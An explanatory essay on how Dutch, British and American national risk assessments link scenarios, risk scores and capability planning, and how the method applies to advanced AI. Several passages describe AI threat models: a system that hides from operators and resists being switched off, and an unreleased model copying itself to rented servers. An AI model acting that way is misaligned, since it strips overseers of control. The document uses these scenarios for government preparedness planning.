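# How national risk assessments connect threats, capabilities and plans, and how they apply to advanced AI

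## What is a national risk assessment for?

A national risk assessment is a government's periodic comparison of the serious events that could disrupt the country, usually by how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. The same assessment covers floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks, power cuts and industrial accidents. The practice dates from the early 2000s, when European states widened their security policies from military defence to the protection of civilians, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *National Risk Assessments*. The OECD's *National Risk Assessments* (2018) compares the practice of twenty member countries. The UK Government publishes part of its internal assessment as the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

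Governments carry out national risk assessments because they have to divide limited money among many possible disasters. Higher river walls, a vaccine stockpile and better security for water companies all draw on the same budget. A health ministry knows about epidemics and an energy ministry knows about power stations, so each can make a good case for its own spending, but no ministry is well placed to judge whether extra money would do more good elsewhere.

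The problems that different ministries handle also affect one another. Mennen and van Tuyll (2015), in *Dealing with future risks in the Netherlands*, point out that a fairly minor threat can disrupt a whole society if other systems depend on what fails. In a national power cut, for example, the UK Government would expect the energy department to work with the grid operator to restore supply, every other department to deal with the effects on its own sector, such as hospitals or schools, and the Cabinet Office to coordinate, according to an update on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry. If each ministry did its own assessment, they would probably miss many of these effects across sectors and the need to coordinate the response.

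### A flood and a cyber-attack

A river flood or a cyber-attack on a water company could leave a city short of clean water. These two examples are enough to introduce the vocabulary of national risk assessment.

The flood is a hazard, meaning a possible harm that nobody intends, while the cyber-attack is a threat because somebody intends it. Human involvement alone does not make something a threat. *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* (Van der Horst, Pruyt, Wijnmalen and colleagues, 2012), the Dutch government's manual for officials and experts, counts a chemical accident caused by an operator's mistake as a hazard.

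Planners need scenarios because categories such as "flood" and "cyber-attack" are too general to plan for. A scenario is a concrete description of a possible event or process, with its cause, context and consequences. For example, British planners assume a river flood that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In an invented scenario for the water company, criminals get into the control system, the pumps stop, and 200,000 homes have no supply for nine days. Much milder events of this general kind have been reported. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) refers to reported attacks on water systems in at least seven American states in a single month. The US government's audit office, GAO (2026), describes an earlier case in which a water system had to stop pumping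 at one station and run by hand.

Likelihood is the chance that the event happens within a stated period. The British use five years for a flood and two for an attack, because they judge that malicious threats change faster. Impact is the scale of the harm. The British assess seven kinds, including harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment.

Risk combines likelihood and impact, and many textbooks multiply the two. Van der Horst and colleagues keep them apart, partly because a single number doesn't show which of them is high. As a made-up example, suppose that over five years the flood has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would cost €1 billion, while the attack has a 1 per cent chance and would cost €10 billion. Both products come to €100 million, but a government might well accept an occasional €1 billion flood and still reject even a remote chance of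 a €10 billion attack. The estimates also rest on different evidence. Assessors have long records of river levels, but for deliberate acts they mostly have intelligence reports and judgement, so the 1 per cent estimate is much less reliable than the 10 per cent one.

Despite these differences, the two events require similar responses. Either a flood that cuts off the electricity or an intruder can stop the pumps. Hospitals, schools and care homes struggle without water, and they may stay open only if tankers or bottled water reach them. The UK Government therefore prepares for consequences that many risks share. It acknowledges that the standard response may not cope if hundreds of thousands of customers lose their supply or if the outage lasts for weeks or months, and that officials may then have to consider evacuation.

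### From a threat to a plan

A minister cannot decide what to buy just from knowing that the attack is unlikely and very harmful. Several steps connect the assessment to the purchase. The Dutch, British and American systems arrange and name these steps differently, but they are broadly as follows.

| Step | What it supplies to the next step | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Find threats and hazards | A list of themes worth working out | Planners prepare for the last disaster, or for whatever is in the news |
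| Write scenarios | Concrete events with causes and consequences | Experts score a word such as "cyber" while each pictures a different event |
| Assess risk | A likelihood and an impact for each scenario, with reasons | The most persuasive ministry sets the order of priority |
| Analyse capabilities | The gaps between what the scenario demands and what exists, with ways to close them | The government has a ranked list and nobody acts on it |
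| Decide | A choice, a budget and a responsible body | Good advice has no owner |
| Carry out | Trained crews, full depots, new legal powers | The decision exists only on paper |
| Monitor | A record of what has changed, for the next round | Old scenarios go on justifying purchases after the world has moved |

Each group has to do its work with the next group in mind. Van der Horst and colleagues tell scenario writers to keep the impact criteria in mind, since other people will have to score the text. They also want enough detail for a later working group to tell which capabilities the event demands and which already exist. A scenario described only as "a serious attack on the water supply" is too vague for either purpose. If it specifies that 200,000 homes lose water for nine days, someone can work out how many tankers the city needs and compare that with the number in the depot.

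In the Dutch procedure, the working group then uses the scores to look for remedies. It looks at where a scenario scored worst and asks what caused the high score. If most of the harm in the water scenario occurs in hospitals, storage tanks on hospital roofs might prevent much of it. If the scenario scored worst on likelihood, it may be better to disconnect the pumps' control system from the internet. The group starts with a long list so as not to overlook anything, cuts it down, and works out who would have to do what. Senior officials weigh the remaining options by cost, effect and political attention, and they prefer capabilities that help against several types of risk. The cabinet chooses, tells parliament, and reports on the results in a later letter. The UK Government (2026) similarly published an implementation report a year after its Resilience Action Plan.

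Mennen and van Tuyll describe a case in which an assessment did lead to plans. The Dutch assessment of pandemic influenza showed that mass illness could cripple critical infrastructure, and the government and the infrastructure companies then wrote continuity plans for a pandemic. Mennen belonged to the group that compiled the Dutch manual, so this is an insider's example. It also doesn't establish that the plans worked.

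A government that stops after the risk assessment knows what to worry about but not what it must be able to do about it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, think planning for advanced AI is roughly at this stage, with plenty of scenarios that nobody has turned into statements of what a government must be able to do. A government can also make the opposite mistake and buy something that no scenario justifies. A ministry that buys forty water tankers because a supplier offered a discount cannot say whether forty is too many or too few, or whether it should have spent the money on hospital water tanks.

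Even a complete chain can still produce poor plans, because mistakes in one step carry through to the next. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios that the United States once used for national planning concerned terrorism, and in the view of Mengesha and colleagues, the resulting list of capabilities was skewed towards terrorism too.

### Three things called "capability"

In this field "capability", used alone, means what a government and its partners can do to prevent, withstand or recover from an event. Getting drinking water to a hospital within six hours is a capability. It may rest on equipment, people, knowledge, agreements or a law that lets officials requisition tankers, and much of it may belong to private companies. Mengesha and colleagues write each capability as a pair, a function and the target to which the government applies it, so that the example becomes "supply" and "hospitals".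 They keep a separate word, capacity, for how much of a capability a particular government actually has. (The English version of the Dutch manual uses the two words more or less interchangeably, which can puzzle a reader who comes to it from the American literature.)

Attacker capability is a hostile actor's skill and means, for example whether a criminal group can get into the water company's control system and knows what to do once inside. AI capability is what an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software.

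Official documents often use "capabilities" in both senses. In the introduction to its guide, the UK Government writes of emerging AI capabilities that make cyber-attacks faster and easier to launch, and also of the core capabilities it maintains, meaning stockpiles and expert response teams. The context makes each use clear there, but often doesn't in a briefing or headline, where "capabilities are growing quickly" could be a warning about threats or a reassurance about preparedness.

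A national risk assessment can misjudge a threat if it confuses an AI model's capabilities with an attacker's. Suppose a laboratory reports that its new model can find and exploit flaws in industrial software. Whether a particular gang can now shut down a waterworks' pumps depends on further facts, such as whether it can get access to the model, whether the model's safeguards hold, and whether the gang understands waterworks. An analyst who skips those facts will overstate the threat, while one who looks only at the gang's past record will understate it, because AI can lower the skill an attack requires.

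Several AI developers have made "if-then commitments", promises to take set safety measures if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. These thresholds govern the developer's conduct, so a model being below one does not mean that the state need do nothing yet. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a state has to know well before a model reaches the threshold who will act, with what authority and with what resources. Hiring and training people, or passing a law, can easily take longer than developing the next model.

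In the chain, AI capability and attacker capability are part of the scenario and the estimate of its likelihood. The government's capability is a separate, later step. A "capability gap" is always a shortfall in the government's capability, and it can widen as attackers improve even if the government's capability stays the same.

### A scenario is not a forecast

The people who write the nine-day water scenario don't expect events to follow it exactly. The Dutch assessment deals with what could happen and what the country would then need. Van der Horst and colleagues state that it is "not concerned with what will happen in the future". The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) includes a similar warning about its reasonable worst-case scenarios. This is a British term for the worst plausible version of a risk, once planners have set aside the highly unlikely extremes. In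 the British scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill, but the planners say the true share could be higher or lower.

An exercise can reveal real problems in a government even when its scenario is invented. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes sessions in which fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members during a crisis. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyber-attacks. The players had to decide what they would do, which can show, for example, that two ministers each assume the other is in charge.

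Mengesha and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a stranger event, in which an unreleased AI model copies itself from its developer's computers to rented servers elsewhere. Without knowing how likely this is, a planner can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let it order the servers shut down. If the answer to any of these questions is "nobody" or "none", the planner has found a capability gap.

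The official disclaimers that scenarios are not forecasts are slightly overstated, because the Dutch and British methods attach a likelihood to every scenario, and a likelihood is a kind of forecast. The Dutch method reconciles the two by scoring a family of similar events instead of the exact story. For example, assessors estimate the chance that a certain type of terrorist group murders some well-known Dutch person, rather than the chance that one named group kills one named person at one named place. This is sensible, but assessors still have to assign a number or a likelihood class. Where experts have no common basis for choosing one, their disagreement carries over into the ranking, even if the scenario itself is useful.

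### Four classes of advanced-AI risk

Disagreement of that kind is severe for advanced AI. Lists of what could go wrong vary in length. The think tank CNAS (2025) names automated cyber-attacks, worse biological risks and loss of control, while the list in *AI National Security Scenarios* adds, among other things, tyranny by a single actor who controls AI without constraint. Mengesha and colleagues work with four classes:

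- Loss of control: an advanced AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they can no longer stop or correct it.
- Concentration of power: a person, company or government gains, through AI, a degree of power that nobody else can check.
- AI-assisted biological attack: someone uses AI to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen.
- AI-enabled cyber-attack: someone uses AI to break into or disable computer systems, faster or with less skill than the job used to take.

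The older terms "threat" and "hazard" do not fit all of these risks well. An AI-enabled attack on the water company is a threat, and the city needs the same tankers whether or not the criminals had help from a model. Concentration of power can be planned or unplanned, and Mengesha and colleagues include both versions in their scenarios. Loss of control is harder to classify. It is a hazard because no human need intend it, but a system that hides from its operators and resists being switched off would behave much more like an adversary than like a flood. An assessor entering it in the British register would first have to decide whether to judge its likelihood over five years, as for a flood, or over two, as for an attack.

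## How do governments connect threats, capabilities and plans?

Countries differ in who settles such questions. In the Netherlands, a network of research institutes scores each scenario and leaves the decisions to others. In the United Kingdom, the department that would deal with a risk also assesses it. In the United States, states and large cities do most of the work, measuring themselves against a national list of capabilities. The federal government did not order a national risk register until 2025.

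### The Dutch chain, from theme to cabinet decision

The Dutch chain is the easiest to follow because its designers wrote down who does what. The 2012 manual *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* still gives a good picture of a complete system, although the government has since changed parts of the chain.

At the start of each cycle, a steering group of directors-general, the senior civil servants of the ministries involved, chose the themes. A more junior interdepartmental working group prepared their meetings, and the security ministry chaired both groups through the National Coordinator for Security and Counterterrorism (NCTV in Dutch). Suggestions for themes came from the members, the analysts who would write the scenarios, and the safety regions, which carry out safety tasks for the municipalities. Themes could also come from a long-range study or, after a quick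 first analysis, from a sudden public worry.

Before anyone wrote a scenario, the analysts and the ministries agreed on which five-year period it should fall in, where it should take place, which events it had to include and how severe it should be. A more severe flood is also less likely, so by choosing the severity, officials already had some influence over where the flood would rank.

The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts carried out the next step. In 2012 it had six permanent members: the public health institute RIVM, Erasmus University Rotterdam, the research organisation TNO, the Clingendael Institute for international relations, the intelligence service AIVD, and WODC, the security ministry's research centre. They called in other institutes, companies and government services when needed. The network wrote the scenarios, scored them, and compiled a report called the National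 Risk Assessment. It contained the scenarios, their scores and the reasons for each score, a diagram plotting likelihood against impact, and at least one sensitivity analysis, which checks how much the results change when the assumptions do.

The network produced this report in two versions. The public version left out secret information, and sometimes facts that were harmless individually but could damage the state if combined. The full version went to the people who would analyse capabilities. If they had worked from the public version, they might have planned for a vaguer event than the one the network had scored.

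For each scenario or set of related scenarios, a separate working group of experts then looked for capability gaps. The ministry with the most relevant policy field was responsible for the group, with support from the security ministry. The nine-day water failure from the previous section would probably have gone to the ministry of infrastructure and the environment, which was responsible for drinking water at the time.

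Each working group looked only at its own scenario, so a small "Head Group", drawn from the interdepartmental working group, compared their proposals. It considered cost, effect, political attention, the scenario's place in the risk diagram and whether a proposal would bring a quick gain. This led to a findings report with advice for the cabinet. One such report, the Dutch government's *National Safety and Security Findings Report*, made recommendations in five areas: cooperation in crisis management, information gathering, awareness and education, crisis communication, and international capabilities. None of these areas is specific to one kind of disaster, which fits the Head Group's preference for capabilities that help against several.

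The advice then went back through the working group and the steering group to the cabinet. Ministers could assign the measures they adopted to a ministry, a company or another organisation. The House of Representatives received the findings report with the cabinet's progress letter. Members could use the follow-up letter to ask why nothing had happened, but it gave no one a legal means of forcing a ministry to close a gap.

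The safety regions had a parallel procedure with a stronger legal basis. Each region drew up a risk profile at least once every four years, and the law made that profile the basis for its risk policy. A region had to cover every type of disaster that could strike it, whereas the national government chose a limited number of scenarios each year. Municipal councils could add risks of their own and say which risks they wanted the region to deal with first.

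### Why the scorers don't set policy

The Dutch gave the scoring to analysts with no budget at stake, because a ministry that expects money for flood defences has a reason to want a high score for floods. If the same officials scored the scenario and asked for the money, nobody could tell whether the score was honest. The analysts judged every scenario by the same criteria.

Keeping the two apart also lets ministers depart from the ranking. Suppose the flood scores worse than the attack on the water company, but the government could greatly reduce the risk of the attack for €2 million and would need €2 billion to make any difference to the flood risk. It may be right to start with the water company, and ministers can justify that without changing the flood's score. The manual quotes the risk scholar Marjolein van Asselt, who describes the scores as input for "a broader and more sober appraisal".

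The network was only partly independent of the government. Two of its six core members were an intelligence service and a ministry's research centre. Ministry officials could join the groups that wrote scenarios, and the steering group chose the themes, commissioned the report and decided whether to accept it. Under the manual, if the analysts could not agree to officials' demands about the public version, the steering group could publish what remained of the text under its own name. This rule meant that analysts did not have to sign something they disagreed with, but readers of the public version might never find out what the disagreement was about.

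There are good reasons for some of these ties. Much of the evidence on terrorism and espionage is secret, so the scores would probably be worse if the intelligence service didn't take part. The ministries also know things that a research institute may not, such as how many people the existing evacuation plans could really move, which affects the likely harm from a flood. I expect any workable system to need some contact between scorers and officials, so the important question is who decides the final score. The network did so in the Dutch system, though officials had the final say over what the public could read.

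### From a yearly assessment to a six-year strategy

The Dutch government devised its strategy in 2007 and has used it since 2008. In the *Letter of 9 April 2015 from the Minister of Security and Justice* (2015), the minister told parliament that other countries had regarded the original strategy as one of the first of its kind. He also announced that the government would change it by replacing the yearly assessment with a broad profile every four years and adding a new capability programme to set priorities.

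The minister gave flexibility as the main reason. The programme would draw on exercises, real incidents at home and abroad, and studies of new technology, as well as capability analyses. A four-yearly profile probably had another advantage, because it can give a complete overview at one moment, while a yearly assessment with a handful of new scenarios never does. It also matched the schedule the safety regions already used.

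The change also weakened the link between risk scoring and capability analysis. Under the manual, capability analysis was a fixed step after scoring. In 2015 the minister wrote only that it "should be possible" to carry out a separate analysis based on the new profile. The steering committee would monitor the capability programme and make recommendations, but the programme would be harder to trace back to any particular scenario because its input would come from many places.

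In the same letter, he described a more direct route from impact to policy. The government had reviewed its list of critical infrastructure and divided it into two categories. A process belonged in the higher category if its failure could have at least one of these effects:

- about €50 billion in damage, or a fall of about 5 per cent in real income
- more than 10,000 people dead, seriously injured or chronically ill
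- more than a million people with emotional problems or serious problems with basic survival
- the breakdown of at least two other sectors

The lower category's thresholds for damage and for people affected were a tenth of the higher category's. Drinking water and the main flood defences went into the higher category, and regional electricity distribution into the lower one. Labelled operators became part of the national crisis structure, and the label could affect which of their staff needed security screening. The government could do all this without first scoring a full scenario for each waterworks.

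The *National Risk Profile 2016* (National Network of Safety and Security Analysts, 2016), the first four-yearly profile, compares thirty scenarios across eight themes. Five had the highest overall impact: a flood from the sea, a severe influenza pandemic, a power failure that spreads to other systems, a nuclear disaster in the Netherlands, and a river flood. The profile describes existing capabilities for most types of risk, but leaves identifying the missing ones to a later capability analysis.

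The government changed the schedule again in 2019. The same network, under its Dutch name, Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, produced an "integrated risk analysis", the *Geïntegreerde risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2019), and the government published a new strategy that year. According to the NCTV's *National Security Strategy*, the cycle would now repeat every three years. The NCTV commissioned the 2019 analysis, whereas the steering committee had commissioned the 2016 profile. This may make little difference in practice, since the NCTV had long prepared and chaired the committee's meetings.

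Three years later, the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts published the *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022), which also covers the Caribbean parts of the kingdom. The network's membership had changed by then. The colophon of the Dutch edition, the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), lists a second intelligence service (the military one) and the economics firm SEO, but no longer lists Erasmus University. As before, the analysts scored specific scenarios over roughly five years. They also discussed developments over ten to twenty years, without scoring them, and a few "wild cards" at the edge of what they considered plausible. Because of the war in Ukraine, they added a study of how it might continue, escalate or calm down.

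The Dutch government used these assessments as the basis for *The Security Strategy for the Kingdom of the Netherlands*, which runs from 2023 to 2029. The government says it started with the analysts' assessment of the threats, then examined how well the country could withstand them, and finally chose twelve lines of action, such as better protection of critical infrastructure and more preparation for pandemics. Ministries turn these lines of action into their own policies and crisis plans, and each minister remains responsible for their own field.

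The middle stage is a new form of the capability analysis. The government held sessions with the policy officers and coordinators responsible for each threat and asked them where the country was vulnerable. It says it wanted to find the most pressing gaps rather than build a complete picture. The sessions covered all the themes from the risk assessment, which the old working groups could not have done in one year. But they seem lighter than the exercise in the manual, and they relied on officials to point out weaknesses in their own policies. This mostly removed the separation between scorers and policymakers that the threat assessment had kept.

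Ministries discuss progress every six months, and the National Security Council, a cabinet committee, takes up any dilemmas. The Dutch government promised an interim review in 2026, starting with an updated risk assessment. In July 2024, the network published a trend analysis. Most of the risks had grown, according to a summary for local officials, the Veiligheidsregio Brabant-Noord's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid juli 2024* (2024). The government told parliament that the network had seen a transition in four domains since 2022, and that the government would step up its work within the existing strategy.

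By the summer of 2026, the review had not replaced that strategy. In its strategy for security policy abroad, *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026), the Dutch cabinet still calls the 2023–2029 strategy and its underlying risk assessment the framework for the whole government. The full assessment behind Dutch policy was then four years old, which matched the interval the minister had chosen in 2015 but exceeded the three-year cycle of 2019.

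### Britain: the owner of a risk also scores it

Britain assesses its risks in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The Cabinet Office runs the risk assessment system through its COBR Directorate, named after the briefing rooms where ministers meet in an emergency. The government formed the directorate in 2025 from two older units, one for long-term resilience and one for immediate crises. Each risk has a lead government department responsible for it. For example, the health department would lead on a pandemic.

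The department that owns a risk estimates its likelihood and impact using a common method. Independently chaired panels of technical and scientific experts then review these estimates. The same department also leads the planning for that risk. In its Resilience Action Plan of July 2025, the UK government wrote that its lead departments plan for every risk in the assessment.

This is nearly the reverse of the Dutch arrangement. It makes accountability simpler, because the officials who understand a risk best both assess it and prepare for it, so they can't blame a separate institute for a wrong assessment. But it also gives a department a motive to misjudge the risk, since a low score can make its own task easier and a high one can strengthen its case for more money. The expert panels are there partly to catch this, but they review an estimate the department has already made, and they may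 find it harder to change that estimate than to make their own.

Outsiders see only the National Risk Register, which the government first published in 2008 and updated in January 2025 and again in July 2026. The July update added seven risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, including cyber-attacks on water infrastructure and on police systems. One of the others, "digital resilience failure", draws on the worldwide computer outage that a faulty CrowdStrike update caused in July 2024. The government also took the loss of Russian gas supplies off the register, because the country now relies on them less. It can therefore remove a threat when the country becomes less exposed to it, even if the hostile state is as hostile as before.

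The National Resilience Planning Assumptions connect the assessment to the plans. They describe the scale of the consequences that planners should be ready for, based on the reasonable worst-case scenarios. A planner responsible for emergency water can therefore work from one set of figures, whether a flood or a cyber-attack has cut off the supply.

The UK Government uses the National Capabilities Assessment to compare those assumptions with what it actually has. According to its July 2026 report on the Resilience Action Plan, officials held sessions on all 23 response capabilities in that year's assessment. For the first time, they had a dedicated red team to challenge the assessment and look for mistakes, with support from the Government Office for Science. The government says it is now dealing with the "systemic findings".

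It doesn't say what those findings were. The assessment is internal, so nobody outside government can tell which of the 23 capabilities fell short, or by how much. There is good reason to keep a list of the country's weak points from attackers, but the secrecy means parliament and the public have to take the government's word for its own progress. A red team can make the assessment more accurate, but it works for the government, and outsiders cannot compare its criticisms with what ministers did next. The assessment also seems narrower than the Dutch idea of a capability, since it covers emergency response and the Dutch also included prevention.

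A UK parliamentary committee has complained about secrecy more generally. It asked ministers not to be "unduly opaque" about security, and to update it yearly on the Resilience Action Plan and related strategies. The government does report to parliament in an Annual Resilience Statement, similar to the Dutch progress letter. It has also developed a programme of independent panels to examine its plans for the most severe crises, and ran a pilot in December 2025. If these panels publish their conclusions, they could fill some of the gap.

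National plans also depend on local organisations, which meet in local resilience forums, and the government has begun to examine their capabilities separately. The first round, in September 2024, covered evacuation and shelter, community resilience and local coordination. Three more rounds have since covered subjects including floods, cyber-attacks and the loss of the water supply. The rounds helped departments find mismatches between local and national plans. A national assessment could easily miss these, because a department's plan may be otherwise sound but rely on a local depot that does not exist.

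Local bodies also have the strongest legal duties. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires emergency services, councils and some other organisations to assess risks and maintain plans. The government was reviewing the act in 2026. The Welsh government keeps a classified register that adapts the British assessment to Welsh conditions, and the Scottish government is developing a separate assessment.

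British officials update the risks in their national assessment on a rolling basis rather than all at once. They are also reviewing how they assess risks and considering whether to use several scenarios for each one. Any changes would take effect from 2027.

### The United States: capabilities first, a register later

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security started instead by asking what the whole country, including its states and cities, had to be able to do. It used the fifteen national planning scenarios, most of them about terrorism, to draw up a list of tasks, then grouped those tasks. The resulting Target Capabilities List, published in 2007, had 37 entries, with activities and performance measures for each.

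President Obama replaced this approach in 2011 with a directive on national preparedness. The directive led to a National Preparedness Goal and a shorter list of "core capabilities", 31 at first and 32 since a revision in 2015. They fall under prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery, and a few, such as planning, belong to all five. The list covers cybersecurity and mass care, which includes food and shelter for people who have lost their homes.

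States, territories and large urban areas use the list to assess themselves in two procedures. Every three years, they complete a Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment, in which they choose the events that would test them most, describe the effects, and set a target for each capability, such as sheltering a certain number of people within a certain number of hours. Every year, they complete a Stakeholder Preparedness Review, in which they estimate how much of each target they could meet and describe the gaps. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses the results in a yearly national report.

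This has an advantage over a ranking of risks because the results describe things a government can buy or train for. It has the same weakness as the Dutch sessions, since states grade themselves. A state might exaggerate its gaps to get more federal money, or understate them because its governor wants to hear that the state is ready. Because each state picks its own events and targets, a score of 70 per cent may mean different things in different states.

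States have to complete the reviews to receive certain federal preparedness grants. However, they have no general obligation to close the gaps they report, even if they report the same gap year after year.

For a long time, the United States had a detailed list of capabilities but no regular public register of national risks like the British one. In March 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) ordered a register and gave the national security adviser 240 days to coordinate its development with the budget director and other agencies. The register was to quantify "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure, the systems connected to it and the people who use them. The results would guide federal budget priorities, the intelligence agencies, and investment by states and companies.

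On paper this ties risk to money more closely than either European system does, because the budget director takes part from the start. But it covers only infrastructure and its users, and read literally it would leave out an operator's mistake at a chemical plant, which is neither natural nor malign. The president also asked for a move away from the "all-hazards" approach, under which a government prepares for every kind of event together, and towards a "risk-informed" one. This presumably means putting more money into the most serious risks and less into general readiness. The Dutch and British governments both describe their own strategies as all-hazards. The two approaches can be compatible, since a government may assess all hazards and still set priorities among them.

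The deadline for the register passed in mid-November 2025, and its status in autumn 2026 is unclear. The president told his adviser to publish a National Resilience Strategy but, for the register, asked him only to coordinate its development, so it could be finished but unpublished. That would conflict with the plan to guide private investment, since companies need to see the register's numbers to use them.

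The strategy was due by mid-June 2025, but the White House announced it in June 2026, as the "America First Resilience Strategy". The announcement did not mention the register. A news-agency report, Dainik Hawk's *हर संकट से निपटने की तैयारी*, lists the strategy's four principles as setting priorities, modernising, spreading resources over different places, and simplifying procedures. The administration wants to apply them to national security, the economy, public health and safety, and infrastructure. The principles are too general for a state official to work out from them how many shelters or tankers to provide.

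Obama's 2011 directive is on the president's list of policies for review, so the core capabilities may not last in their present form. The division of work between federal, state and local governments is also changing. The National Association of Counties (NACo) told its members in *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness* that the order did not move any responsibilities or costs to them. Common Dreams' *'Batshit Insane'*, a critical article that relies on reporting by Politico, says that by the autumn of 2026 the head of FEMA, Cameron Hamilton, was telling state officials they would have to handle most disasters without federal help. FEMA had just reported that state disaster agencies are typically short of staff and money, and that many depend heavily on federal aid. If both accounts are right, the states are taking on more of the plan while many lack the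 means to carry it out.

The American column in the table below is therefore split in two, between the established state reviews and the new register.

| | Netherlands | United Kingdom | United States: state reviews | United States: national register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The NCTV commissions the assessment, the analysts' network writes it, and the cabinet decides on policy | The Cabinet Office runs the system, and lead departments own individual risks | States, territories and urban areas, with a method from FEMA | The national security adviser, with the budget director |
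| Time horizon | About five years for scored scenarios, with a broader look at ten to twenty | Two to five years | No common period for likelihood | None in the order |
| Frequency | Assessments in 2016, 2019 and 2022; a six-year strategy with a review due in 2026 | Rolling updates; public registers in January 2025 and July 2026 | Threats every three years, capabilities every year | At least every four years |
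| Publicity | Public assessment; the 2012 rules allow a fuller confidential version | Classified assessment, public register, internal capabilities assessment | National summary from FEMA | The order does not require publication |
| Does the capability step bind anyone? | Not by itself; the cabinet has to adopt a measure and a ministry has to carry it out | No published duty to close the gaps; local bodies have a legal duty to assess risks and plan | Certain grants depend on completing the reviews, but not on closing the gaps | The order contains no capability step; the numbers are meant to inform budgets |

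## How is a scenario written, and how is a set of scenarios chosen?

The Dutch, British and American systems differ in who scores a risk and who acts on it, but they all start from a written description of an event. Anything left out of that description is hard to correct later. If the water scenario omits hospitals, scorers have no reason to count patients, or planners to set aside tankers for them.

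### What a scenario contains

*Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities*, the 2012 Dutch manual, divides a scenario into context, cause, event and consequences. In the invented nine-day water failure, the context might be a hot August and a water company with a single control room. The context should also cover how vulnerable people, property and society are, because the same event does more harm in a heatwave. The cause includes both an underlying cause, which could be the company's decision to connect its pumps to the internet, and a trigger, which could be an employee opening a criminal's email.

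In the event itself, the pumps stop and 200,000 homes lose water. The consequences include school closures, struggling hospitals, the emergency services' response, and the effects on what the Dutch call the country's five vital interests: territory, physical safety, the economy, the environment, and social and political stability.

Writers also have to account for existing policy. If the company already has a contract for emergency tankers, a scenario without that contract would exaggerate the harm, and the capability working group might recommend tankers that the company can already call on.

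A Dutch scenario must be plausible, though it need not be likely. The writers must also expect it to have a national impact and to damage at least one vital interest. The water scenario might be too local, since nine days without water in one city is a serious emergency but perhaps not a national one. A writer could fix this by having the criminals attack several companies that use the same control software, although that would make the event less likely.

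The scorers and the capability working group both need concrete facts, such as the location, the weather and the number of people, but the scenario shouldn't supply the scores. Writers should cut any detail that doesn't bear on the story, because it distracts the experts doing the scoring.

The writer's choices can change a scenario's impact score. Dutch scorers count the direct effects of an event and those that follow automatically. They count harm from the authorities' later decisions only if those decisions are part of the scenario. In the manual's example, a chemical plant has a serious accident and the authorities evacuate part of the population. Harm from the evacuation counts only if the writer included the evacuation in the scenario, so adding a sentence about it can raise the impact score without any change to the accident.

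### Incidents and slow processes

Most scenarios describe an incident, which has a recognisable beginning. The writer needs different facts for a hazard and for a threat. For a chemical accident, experts want to know what leads up to it, which safety laws apply and whether companies obey them. For an attack, they need to know the attackers' intentions and capability, and the target's weak points. Under the Dutch manual's checklist for weak points, a computer system counts as highly vulnerable if, for example, it has many internet connections, no decent backup and too few competent staff. Attack scenarios also depend heavily on current political and social conditions, so they probably go out of date sooner than flood scenarios.

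A process scenario describes harm that builds up gradually. The manual's example is asbestos from the 1970s to the 1990s. There was no single asbestos disaster, but the harm became visible over time, for instance in rising hospital admissions. The writer has to describe how the harm develops and how the government responds over that time. For these scenarios, Dutch analysts normally place the five-year scoring period further in the future, perhaps 10 to 15 or 20 to 25 years from now, and they may score more than one period.

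Advanced AI could cause both kinds of event. A model that copies itself to rented servers is an incident, because officials can say when it happened and call an emergency meeting. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report by the Canadian think tank CIGI, also describes "gradual disempowerment", in which competition pushes companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to AI until people have little economic or political influence left. A government that writes only incident scenarios would miss this risk, because there may never be a particular day when it prompts an emergency meeting.

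### A scenario stands for many similar events

Dutch assessors estimate the likelihood of a whole cluster of events with the same theme and similarly serious consequences, as in the example of the murdered public figure, because every added detail makes an exact story less likely. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance over five years that criminals cut off a Dutch city's water for at least a week. If the scenario names one of ten equally exposed companies and sets the attack in August, the chance of that exact story falls to about 1 in 12,000. If assessors scored exact stories, a detailed scenario would rank below a vague one simply because it included more detail.

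The details still matter for impact and capabilities, since planners can't work out how many water tankers they need from a cluster of possible events. Dutch analysts therefore treat each scenario as one point on a continuum of possible events and score its consequences as written. Before they can estimate likelihood, they have to agree how far the cluster extends, because an attack that stops a city's water for at least a week is more likely than one that stops it for at least a month.

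### How bad should it be?

Dutch writers can make a scenario more or less severe by changing its circumstances. The same chemical leak is worse if the wind blows towards a town, if more people are outside or if a hospital stands nearby. Each change also affects how likely the scenario is.

British planners usually set the severity by writing one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. This is practical because a city that can supply 200,000 homes for nine days can probably supply 50,000 homes for three.

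However, someone has to decide where "reasonable" ends. They can use long records for river floods, but they have much less evidence for an attack that has never happened. Two departments could set different limits in good faith, and one risk would then look worse than another mainly because its department was more cautious.

Milder events can also need different capabilities, not just smaller amounts of the same ones. If water fails for two days without warning, the response mostly has to be fast, because hospitals need water within hours. If it fails for six weeks, officials may also have to find replacement pumps and consider evacuation. A plan for an unstoppable pandemic may include little about how to stop one that border checks and contact tracing could contain. This is the best argument for using several variants of a risk, which the British government is now considering.

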